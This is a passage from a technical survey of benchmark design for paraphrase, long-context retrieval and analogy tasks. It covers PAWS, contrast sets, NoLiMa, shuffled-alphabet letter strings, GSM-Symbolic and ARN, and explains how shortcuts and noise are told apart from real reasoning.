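Templates make it easy to control overlap, but they produce sentences that few people would write. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to real sentences. A solver has to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things.

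Such pairs were rare in the standard training data, a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. About 1,000 of its pairs contained exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues made new pairs, using sentences from Quora and Wikipedia:

1. A program labels each word or phrase in a sentence by type, such as adjective, person or place.
2. It exchanges words of the same type and keeps the result if a language model finds it nearly as probable as the original. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
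3. For Wikipedia, another program translates sentences into German and back, and keeps results that share most of their words with the original, with a preference for those with a different order.
4. People correct or reject the swapped sentences, and five raters judge whether each pair is a paraphrase. The dataset keeps pairs on which at least four agree.

Adding only the back-translated pairs would have created a new cue. On Wikipedia, 88% of the swapped pairs were not paraphrases, while 95% of the back-translated pairs were, so a solver could have guessed the label by recognizing the style of machine translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also paired each swapped sentence with the back-translation of its original. If the swap changed the meaning, this pair is not a paraphrase, so back-translated sentences occur with both labels.

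The table shows accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs and on the PAWS pairs made from Quora.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | PAWS before training on it | PAWS after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score 31.3%. BERT scored 33.5%, which means it almost always answered "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its score to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged.

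The bag-of-words model, which ignores nearly all word order, learned almost nothing from the new pairs. After training on the pairs from Wikipedia, it scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase", while BERT scored 90.4%. The bag-of-words result is good evidence that shared words no longer reveal the label.

Training on one source only partly transferred to the other. Zhang and colleagues measured this for DIIN using the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect score is 100. On Wikipedia pairs, DIIN scored 46.0 with no PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora part and 92.9 after training on the Wikipedia part. Training on the Quora part therefore produced about half the gain of training on pairs of the same kind as the test. A benchmark that comes with its own training set will show the larger gain, so a score on a second source is a better measure of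 the skill.

*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) does the reverse of PAWS by collecting paraphrases that share as few words as possible. These pairs catch a solver that rejects paraphrases because their words differ, which is the more relevant mistake for far analogies.

### Contrast sets

HANS and PAWS are separate datasets, each built to expose one kind of cue. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) suggest that benchmark authors do something similar for every new benchmark, by taking an item from the test set and making small edits that change the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", she is picked first and the progression follows. Replacing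 *once* with *before* reverses the order of events but keeps the topic, length and nearly all the words the same.

Gardner and colleagues also score each group as a whole. A model's consistency is the share of groups in which it gets every item right, including the original. This can be far lower than its accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 100 groups of four items, and a model gets 320 of the 400 items right, or 80%. Its consistency is also 80% if its 80 errors are confined to 20 groups, but only 20% if each error falls in a different group.

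| Where the errors fall | Groups fully right |
|---|---|
| Four in each of 20 groups | 80% |
| Independently of each other | 0.8⁴, or 41% |
| One in each of 80 groups | 20% |

A model that relies on a shortcut tends to score well on single items but poorly on whole groups, because a cue that works for three items in a group fails on the fourth. But a model that answers 80% of items correctly, with independent errors, will get all four items right in only 41% of groups. A drop of that size is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, and consistency scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable.

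Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. The last column below is not in their paper. It is the product of the accuracies, which estimates what consistency would be if errors were independent.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, judging movie reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
| PERSPECTRUM, judging whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77% |
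| UD English, attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 30% |
| BoolQ, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | about 17% |

The UD English result is the clearest sign of a shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase modifies *talks*, and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it modifies *demanded*. The model got every sentence right in fewer groups than it would have if its errors were independent, so it often got one sentence right and the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues think it had a fixed preference for one of the two words and ignored the rest of the phrase.

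BoolQ shows the opposite. Its groups have nearly six items on average, so a consistency of 59.0% is high for a model that gets 71.1% of the edited items right. The errors must have been concentrated in certain groups, perhaps because some passages were hard. The figure is uncertain because there are only 70 groups, and the drop from 86.1% to 59.0% does not prove that the model relied on cues.

Part of any drop in a model's score could also come from edits that make an item harder or less clear. Gardner and colleagues checked this by answering items that other members of the team had edited. On three of four datasets, their own scores fell by at most three points. On Quoref, they fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so the edits probably caused some of the 15-point drop they measured for a model on that dataset.

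For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so editing 1,000 items would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built the benchmark make the edits, since they know best what the items should measure. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then target that model's peculiarities and make the benchmark unfair in the same way that filtering does.

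Edits can introduce new cues. In one published group, the original sentence is true of a pair of pictures, and all three edited sentences are false. If every group were like this, a solver could do well by recognizing which sentences were edited. Benchmark designers can prevent this by starting with equal numbers of true and false original sentences.

The method can reveal a model's errors, but even full consistency doesn't prove that the model has the skill. A group contains only a few of the possible edits, and the model might fail on another one.

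None of the ten datasets contains analogies, but the method suits them well if the query changes and the options stay the same. In this invented example, both queries have the options "The guard whistled because the thief fled" and "The thief fled because the guard whistled". The query "The dog barked because the cat ran" matches the first option, since in both, running away causes a noise. The query "The cat ran because the dog barked" matches the second. Each query shares the same words with both options, so counting shared words can't solve either item.

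A solver could still match the clauses in order, pairing the barking dog with the whistling guard. Rewriting the options with *so*, as in "The thief fled, so the guard whistled", reverses their clauses. But if every option used *so*, matching in order would always be wrong, and a solver could exploit that by doing the opposite. Half of the groups should therefore use *because* in the options and the other half *so*.

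### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The second design removes all words shared by the question and the answer. Its best-known use is in testing whether a model can find and use one fact in a long text. The usual test hides a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack. In a common version described in *Nevermind* (2024), the haystack is a set of essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as "the best thing to do in San Francisco", and the question, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", repeats those words.

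Nine of the question's ten words appear in the needle. A program can therefore find the needle in a text of any length by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, without understanding the text or the question. Recent papers still use such tests. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides the sentence "The secret passphrase is", followed by a random code, and asks for the secret passphrase. The random code ensures that no model has seen the answer in training, but the question still repeats words from the needle. This overlap is reasonable in a study of how models copy text, but it makes the test unsuitable for measuring how well they understand it.

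Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the needle and the question in *NoLiMa*, whose name stands for "no literal matching". In one item, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The only link between them is that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder question is who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. Some needles also have a second version that mentions the opera house before the name.

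The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and needles. The name in the needle varies, so a model can't learn that the answer is always Yuki. To build the haystacks, Modarressi and colleagues joined short random extracts from books, then removed two kinds of accidental help or interference:

- An embedding model looked for words in the haystack close in meaning to the question's key words, and the researchers removed those that could mislead.
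- Llama 3.3 70B looked for passages that might answer a question by themselves, and the researchers checked what it flagged.

Each needle appears at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which gives 58 × 26 × 5 = 7,540 tests at every length.

NoLiMa measures word overlap with ROUGE-1, here the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. The usual needle-in-a-haystack test scores 0.905 and NoLiMa scores 0.069. AnaloBench has a similar rule against shared words but reports no overlap score.

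### NoLiMa's scores by length

Modarressi and colleagues first tested each model on texts of at most 1,000 tokens. For each pair of question and needle, they calculated the model's average score at each of three short lengths and kept the highest. The model's base score is the mean of these highest scores across all pairs.

| Model | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
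| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.1% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 94.2% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 59.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 86.4% | 75.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1% | 81.6% | 68.8% | 49.0% | 34.3% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.8% |

All of these models accept texts of at least 128,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest text length at which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. GPT-4o has a base score of 99.3%, which puts its threshold at 84.4%, and its effective length is 8,000 tokens. The effective length is 16,000 tokens for GPT-4.1 and only 2,000 for Llama 4 Maverick.

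Reasoning before answering helped, but longer texts still lowered scores. On the ten hardest pairs, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick came out after most of the others in the table, but their results were very different from each other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

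Small open models still lose much of their accuracy on long texts. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. Its accuracy on QA-1, another question-answering task, fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same range.

### Putting the literal matches back

Modarressi and colleagues tested whether the missing words caused the drop by putting them back into the questions. When the question was who lives next to the Semper Opera House, Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to perfect even at 32,000 tokens. The needles and haystacks were the same, so length alone can't explain its low score on the original questions.

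However, the direct question also removes the step from the opera house to Dresden. In another version, the model got the original question with a list of possible names. It still had to know where the opera house is, but the right name now appeared in both the question and the needle. Llama's scores again rose sharply. A list also makes guessing easier, so the literal match explains only part of that gain.

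The researchers then added a misleading sentence to the haystack that mentioned Dresden but had nothing to do with the answer. GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The added sentence works like a near distractor in a story benchmark, since it contains the question's word but not the relation the question is about.

*UNREAL* (2026) found a similar effect with longer passages. The passage with the answer was always present, and the others were either random or retrieved by a search for the question. Retrieved passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. A benchmark that hides the answer in random text may therefore understate how hard it is to search a document about a single subject.

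A needle can also stand out because it has no connection to the text around it, which *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out makes it easier to find. NoLiMa's haystacks jump from one extract to another, which may make the mismatch a little less obvious, but its needles still don't belong to any story. *One Thousand and One Pairs* instead uses pairs of nearly identical claims about novels, one true and one false, written by people who had read the books. This avoids inserting a foreign sentence and keeps the advantage of pairs, but it doesn't allow control over where the evidence appears in the text.

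### Missing knowledge or a missed needle?

When the question and the answer share no words, a model needs knowledge to connect them. A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is can't answer the question about Dresden, however well it searches. A model may therefore fail on NoLiMa because it lacks a fact like this or because it can't find information in a long text.

The base score is the first control. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts, so it knew nearly all the necessary facts, and its fall to 69.7% must have another cause. This argument is weaker for models with low base scores, and it doesn't apply to the small Qwen models because the 2026 study lists no scores for them below 4,000 tokens. Some of Qwen3-4B's errors at that length may come from gaps in its knowledge. A designer could also ask "Which city is the Semper Opera House in?" without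 any haystack, and score each model only on facts that it knows.

The main method in the Qwen study, which adjusts how a model encodes the positions of words depending on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. Changing how positions are encoded shouldn't teach a model where an opera house is, so about 20 percentage points of its failures probably came from not finding or not using the needle.

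*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a second needle, or planted sentence, to NoLiMa items. In one version, this needle states the fact that links the question to the answer. In another, it contradicts what is true in the world, so a model that answers from memory gets the item wrong. Comparing the two versions can show whether a model uses the text or its own knowledge.

Adding the second needle as a control also brings back word overlap. If the needle is "The Semper Opera House is in Dresden", for example, it shares *Dresden* with the question and *Semper Opera House* with the first needle. A program could then find the answer by following two literal matches, which NoLiMa was designed to prevent. A higher score with the second needle could therefore come from the overlap or from no longer needing to know where the opera house is.

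The same study also requires the model to cite the needles that support its answer, which helps separate the causes of failure without adding words to the haystack. A model that cites the sentence about the opera house but gives a wrong answer has found the needle and failed at a later step. If it cites an unrelated sentence, it probably failed to find the needle, although it may have read the right sentence and not seen why it mattered. Search and knowledge can never be separated completely in an item with no shared words, because a solver recognizes the needle only by connecting it to the question.

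Length itself may be a third cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) states in its title that a long text can lower performance even when the model has retrieved the right information. Llama answered the direct questions almost perfectly, so length did no harm when the task was only to match words, but it may still harm the step from the opera house to Dresden. To test that, a designer could mark the needle in the long text and ask the original question. If the model still did worse than in a short text, its difficulty would be making the connection rather than finding the sentence.

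## Altered alphabets and reworded problems

Altering the alphabet or rewording a problem changes its familiar surface but keeps its structure, whereas a contrast set uses small edits that change the answer. A solver that relies on the structure should do equally well on the original and altered versions. A lower score on the altered version may mean that the solver used a shortcut or that the alteration made the problem harder. Researchers have argued over how to interpret these lower scores since 2023, mostly for letter puzzles.

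### GPT-3 and the letter strings

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in 1984 to study analogy using problems that require as little outside knowledge as possible.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. The problems used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence or removing a repeated letter. Harder problems also included one to three generalizations, such as a reversed or doubled target string. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right.

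GPT-3 also beat 40 students on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test. It matched or beat people on three of four sets of verbal analogies, but students did clearly better on story analogies. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to solve many kinds of analogy problem without training on them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated three of the experiments with the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The matrix and story results replicated, but the model did not beat people on letter strings.

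Webb and colleagues invented the matrices for their study, so the matrices could not have been in GPT-3's training data. This was less certain for letter-string problems, since many web pages discuss them.

### One item in two alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. Their alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e.

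In one problem with this alphabet, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. In the printed order, *n* comes right after *t*, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after *c* is *s*, so the answer is p d i s.

| Rule the solver follows | Ordinary alphabet, i j k l | Shuffled alphabet, p d i c |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter one step in the printed order | i j k m | p d i s |
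| Move the last letter one step in the ordinary alphabet | i j k m | p d i d |
| Copy the new letter from the example | i j k e | p d i n |

The first two rules give the same answer in the ordinary alphabet, so only the shuffled version can tell them apart.

Hodel and West also widened the step from one letter to two. With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on most kinds of problem. It stayed near the original level only for removing a repeated letter and for sorting, two tasks in which every letter of the answer is already in the problem. Printing the ordinary alphabet in the prompt made little difference, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop.

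The wider step was hard for GPT-3 even in the ordinary alphabet. It scored about 30% on extending a sequence by a two-letter step, and with five-letter steps it did about as badly as with the shuffled alphabet. When Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet but kept one-letter steps, accuracy was higher than with both changes but lower than on the original problems. They did not test people on the altered problems, so their results can't show how much harder the changes made the problems in general.

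### The human baseline

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, recruited 263 people online and gave them problems in the ordinary alphabet, in alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, and in invented alphabets of symbols. On problems without generalizations, people averaged 75% across all alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' fell, most of all with symbols.

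The harder problems are less informative. On problems with one generalization, people averaged only 36%, and they too did much worse with symbols. On problems with three, people and models did badly in every alphabet, so changing the alphabet could not lower scores much.

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices as well. In one version, the missing entry could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right. In another, symbols replaced the digits.

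| Solver | Original | Missing entry moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 correctly identified where the gap was in all nine trials, so it had not simply misread the grid. But a model can answer by continuing the text only when the gap is at the end, so moving the gap to the middle may have changed more than how familiar the problem was.

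Replacing digits with symbols hardly affected the models' performance on the matrices, although symbols hurt it badly in letter-string problems. Lewis and Mitchell left out the matrices in which digits rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining matrices can be solved by checking which entries are the same. Together with Hodel and West's results on repeated letters, this suggests that the models struggled to follow an unfamiliar order, rather than with unfamiliar characters as such.

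### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered a similar explanation in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a shuffled alphabet requires a solver to count to find letters' positions in a list, and language models of the time counted badly. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and compared it with nearly 200 people.

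Ordinary GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. A version that could run code did about as well as people, but it scored only 22.5% when Webb and colleagues told it not to run code, so the improvement came from running code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words first raised its score a little, but not to the human level.

The human level was not high. An earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), lists 50 errors by the code version on 120 problems, an accuracy of 58%. The code version failed all 20 problems that asked it to fix a sequence with one wrong letter, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. It also got nine of the ten problems with a two-letter step wrong. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to find the step size. It used code on the tenth and got it right. The sample is small, but it fits the counting explanation well.

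Lewis and Mitchell object that solving such a problem doesn't require knowing that *b* is the sixth letter, only understanding what "next" means in the printed order. They had also checked that the models understood this. When GPT-4 was asked directly for the letter after or before a given one, it was right at least 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved.

By contrast, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, although the intervals ran only from −2 to 2. The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. To solve a letter-string problem, a solver has to see that *n* is one step after *t*, then take one step from *c*. Webb and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the step between two letters, and Lewis and Mitchell tested whether it could take a step from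 a given letter. GPT-4 seems to have been able only to take the step.

The reply answers the criticism that the models could solve only problems like those in their training data. A new shuffled alphabet, made after GPT-4's training, gave nearly identical results. But the reply does not establish that counting was the only difficulty, because the code both found the letters' positions and turned b f z t into 6 7 8 9, a sequence as familiar as the ordinary alphabet. Webb and colleagues accept this and point out that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms. They did not test the code version on symbol alphabets, and the reply does not address the moved gap in the matrices.

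### Children and a list of symbols

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) used easier problems, with strings of two to four characters. Children aged seven to nine, adults and four models solved the same five problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list of keyboard symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
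|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children started at about Claude 3.5's level and did no worse when the alphabet changed, so changing the alphabet does not necessarily hurt a weak solver.

Stevenson and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 could name neighboring characters about equally well in all three alphabets when asked directly. But when each rule appeared alone in a very short analogy, every model had trouble with steps backward and steps of two in the symbol list. Repeating a character, which doesn't depend on order, caused no trouble. Like GPT-4, the models could take a step when told to, but often failed to infer it from an example.

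The models could write at most ten tokens, so they couldn't write out their reasoning before answering. Current models usually reason first and can often run code, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Even in the ordinary alphabet, a model can have trouble moving a letter by one place. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a small Gemma model was given two solved examples in which the first of three letters moved back by one. It then got the unchanged third letter right every time, but the changed first letter right 23.6% of the time. Benchmarks need to score each letter separately to detect this difference, because a single score for the whole string doesn't show which letter was wrong.

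### Answer order and paraphrase

Lewis and Mitchell's last test reused the 18 story problems from Webb and colleagues' comparison of people with models. The solver reads a story and then picks the better analogy from two other stories, which differ from each other in what causes what.

GPT-4 was right on all 18 stories when the correct answer came first and on 13 when it came second. The original data from Webb and colleagues show the same bias, with 16 right against 11, so it is probably real despite the small number of stories. People scored 78% in both orders. GPT-4's average of 86% is higher, but it doesn't show the effect of order. If GPT-4 got credit only for stories it solved in both orders, it would score 72%.

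The stories also contained a surface cue, because the correct answer followed the source story nearly sentence by sentence. In one source story, a mule named Julius sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. In the correct answer, a girl named Cindy goes through the same steps with some records she can't afford. The wrong answer has the same girl and records, but the events are in a different order and fewer sentences match. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct answers so that they no longer followed the source story's sentences so closely.

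| Solver | Original stories | Correct answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% (31 of 36) | 72% (26 of 36) |
| People | 78% (564 of 720) | 70% (503 of 720) |

GPT-4 lost 14 points, but people lost 8 (second row), so GPT-4's loss alone doesn't show that it relied on sentence order. Either people used that cue too or the paraphrases were harder to follow. The remaining difference of about 5 points is two answers out of 36, far too few to show that GPT-4 depended on the cue more than people did.

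### Words mapped to symbols

These studies remove or rewrite meaning. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) instead built new problems that connect meaningful words to strings of characters, then varied one part at a time. In a basic item, *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, and the solver has to find the string for *oval*. The answer is c c, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square.

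A solver can also get "c c" by ignoring the words and continuing the pattern of capital and small letters. Musker and colleagues tested this with a partial-input baseline that showed only the strings. People and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, so correct answers on the basic items don't show that a solver used the words.

To rule out that approach, the researchers wrote items with more pairs. In one, *pants* goes with H # H, *glove* with X # X, *torso* with V, *foot* with Z, *head* with M and *shirt* with V # V. The solver has to complete *hat*. Torso and shirt, the only complete pair, show how the string for a piece of clothing relates to the string for the body part it covers, so the answer is M # M. Four answers would fit the strings equally well, so a solver that ignores the words should be right only 25% of the time.

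| Condition | People | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings only | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Last word unrelated to the others | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| More pairs, words needed | 70% | 70% | 35% | 35% |

These figures are approximate. On the basic items, none of the three models differed significantly from the 18 people in that condition. On the items with more pairs, Claude 3 did about as well as people, but GPT-4 and Llama were not far above the 25% they could have scored from the strings alone.

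Other conditions changed the presentation. Reordering the rows lowered all three models' scores but not people's. Adding an irrelevant row lowered scores by about 25 points for both people and models, so reporting only the models' drop would have been misleading. When all the words were unrelated, people mostly ignored them and lost about 15 points, while Claude 3 and GPT-4 lost 50 to 60, although both could complete the strings when they appeared without the words. Trouble with counting can't explain that failure, since the strings had not changed.

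In a second experiment, Musker and colleagues made the number of characters depend on a fact about the word, such as how many legs an animal has. GPT-4 matched people when the rule was only about categories, such as mammals, but scored 20% to 30% when the rule involved numbers. Musker and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak counting, which supports Webb and colleagues on that point.

### GSM-Symbolic

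The same argument arose over arithmetic. GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems, and its questions may have been in many models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates that keep the text and solution steps but replace names and numbers with variables. The templates also include conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

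Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the scores on the 50 new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, and hypothesize that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. But GPT-4o's score dropped only negligibly.

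GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in scores between question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone can produce gaps of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst would typically differ by about 18 points. The gap is smaller when some questions are much easier than others, but 12 or 15 points is still unremarkable. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses GSM-Symbolic to argue that such studies need confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

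Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. They compared each original question with its own variants, using a model of this form:

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + u(template) + b · variant

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, u is the difficulty of the template, and *variant* is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. If b is zero, rewriting the question does not change p. The estimate of b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models, even before correcting for the number of tests.

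The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with 12, 5 and 40 scores 3.4, and one with 120, 5 and 400 scores 5.4. When they included this measure, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried.

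A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there was no drop, and 21 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants, which looks like more than chance. But all 25 answered the same 100 originals. If those had slightly easier numbers than the variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants even if none had memorized anything.

### The irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%, the best-known result in GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, which is too large a drop to be noise.

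*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released Mirzadeh and colleagues' altered questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. With all 945 included, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and judged only 117 (12.4%) to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

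GPT-4o, one of the models from the original study, also lost almost nothing on the 117 questions. This suggests that the post's results differ from the original ones because of the choice of clauses, not two years of progress. The post instead concludes that the original findings no longer describe the strongest models.

It is harder to judge whether the audit was fair. In one rejected clause, some of a player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers. That would change the total, so a solver was right to use it. Another rejected clause gives an item's price last month as €12. A careful reader would ignore this, so rejecting the clause as ambiguous removes a legitimate distractor. A second audit, by Opus, kept 36% of the clauses and agreed poorly with the first, though the drop on the clauses it kept was also indistinguishable from zero. An audit that keeps only the clauses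 easiest to dismiss will make any solver look robust. Testing people on the full set would show how many of the rejected clauses also mislead careful readers, but nobody did this.

### Telling the explanations apart

A lower score after an alteration can come from reliance on familiar wording, from difficulty that the alteration added, or from noise. Noise is the easiest to check for. The designer makes many variants of each item and compares each one with the original, as Długosz and colleagues did.

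To tell whether a model fails at the analogy or at the added step, the designer needs a matched control task with the same new surface and added step but no analogy. For a shuffled alphabet, the designer would ask how far *n* is from *t* in the printed order, and separately which letter comes one step after *c*. The designer should also test the altered items on people, to catch any that have become ambiguous.

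Suppose a model solves 90% of letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet and 50% in a shuffled one. If it answers both control questions correctly for only 55% of the shuffled problems, the added steps account for the whole drop, since 90% of 55% is about 50%. If it answers both correctly for 95% of them, the added steps should lower its score only to about 86%. The remaining 36-point drop would be good evidence that it had relied on the familiar alphabet.

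## What these tests show about current models

Most scores in the earlier sections come from models that are several years old. A shortcut raises a model's score only if the benchmark allows it and the model uses it. Stronger models may use shortcuts less because they can solve the items properly, or more because they are better at finding patterns. Results from 2025 and 2026 partly show which happens with story analogies, but they cover few models. AnaloBench seems to have no published scores for the strongest models of those years.

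### Large models on ARN's stories

The best recent evidence on large models comes from McGovern and colleagues' ranking version of ARN. A model receives a query story and 20 candidate stories in random order, and scores each candidate from 0 to 10. Stories that illustrate the same proverb as the query should score highest.

| Model | Mean average precision | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
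| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45.1% |

The last column shows how often the model scored a true analogue above a wrong candidate, across all such pairs. Guessing gives 50%, so the Llama models did no better than a random order, and 0.35 is probably about what a random order would score. McGovern and colleagues describe the gap as one between closed and open models, but they tested only small open models, so size and age could explain it just as well.

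GPT-5.2 and Claude probably did not succeed by counting shared words. McGovern and colleagues compared ARN's stories by words, grammar and embeddings, and found similar distributions for true analogues and wrong pairs. The polished style of ARN's near analogies could still help the models, although they probably narrowed the difference in style by dropping 443 of the 1,315 stories for poor grammar.

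The ranking scores also combine near and far analogies, so the published average doesn't show whether GPT-4's weakness on far analogies has disappeared in newer models or only shrunk. For example, if half of the true analogues are near and a model correctly orders 99% of the pairs with a near analogue, an average of 89% would mean that it correctly orders 79% of the pairs with a far one.

A perfect score may be impossible, because the answer key depends on proverbs. In one of the hardest items, a new CEO impulsively pursues a small startup and learns months later that the bid is costing a fortune. The answer key matches this story, under the proverb "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty", with one about someone who keeps burning the turkey by using too much oil. The distractor is about another new CEO, who decides to change a laptop's chip and then realizes that the whole laptop needs a new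 design. He too learns that his plan was wrong only after choosing it, so a model has some reason to rank his story highly. McGovern and colleagues give no human score for the ranking task, so it is unclear how far 0.82 is from the best possible result.

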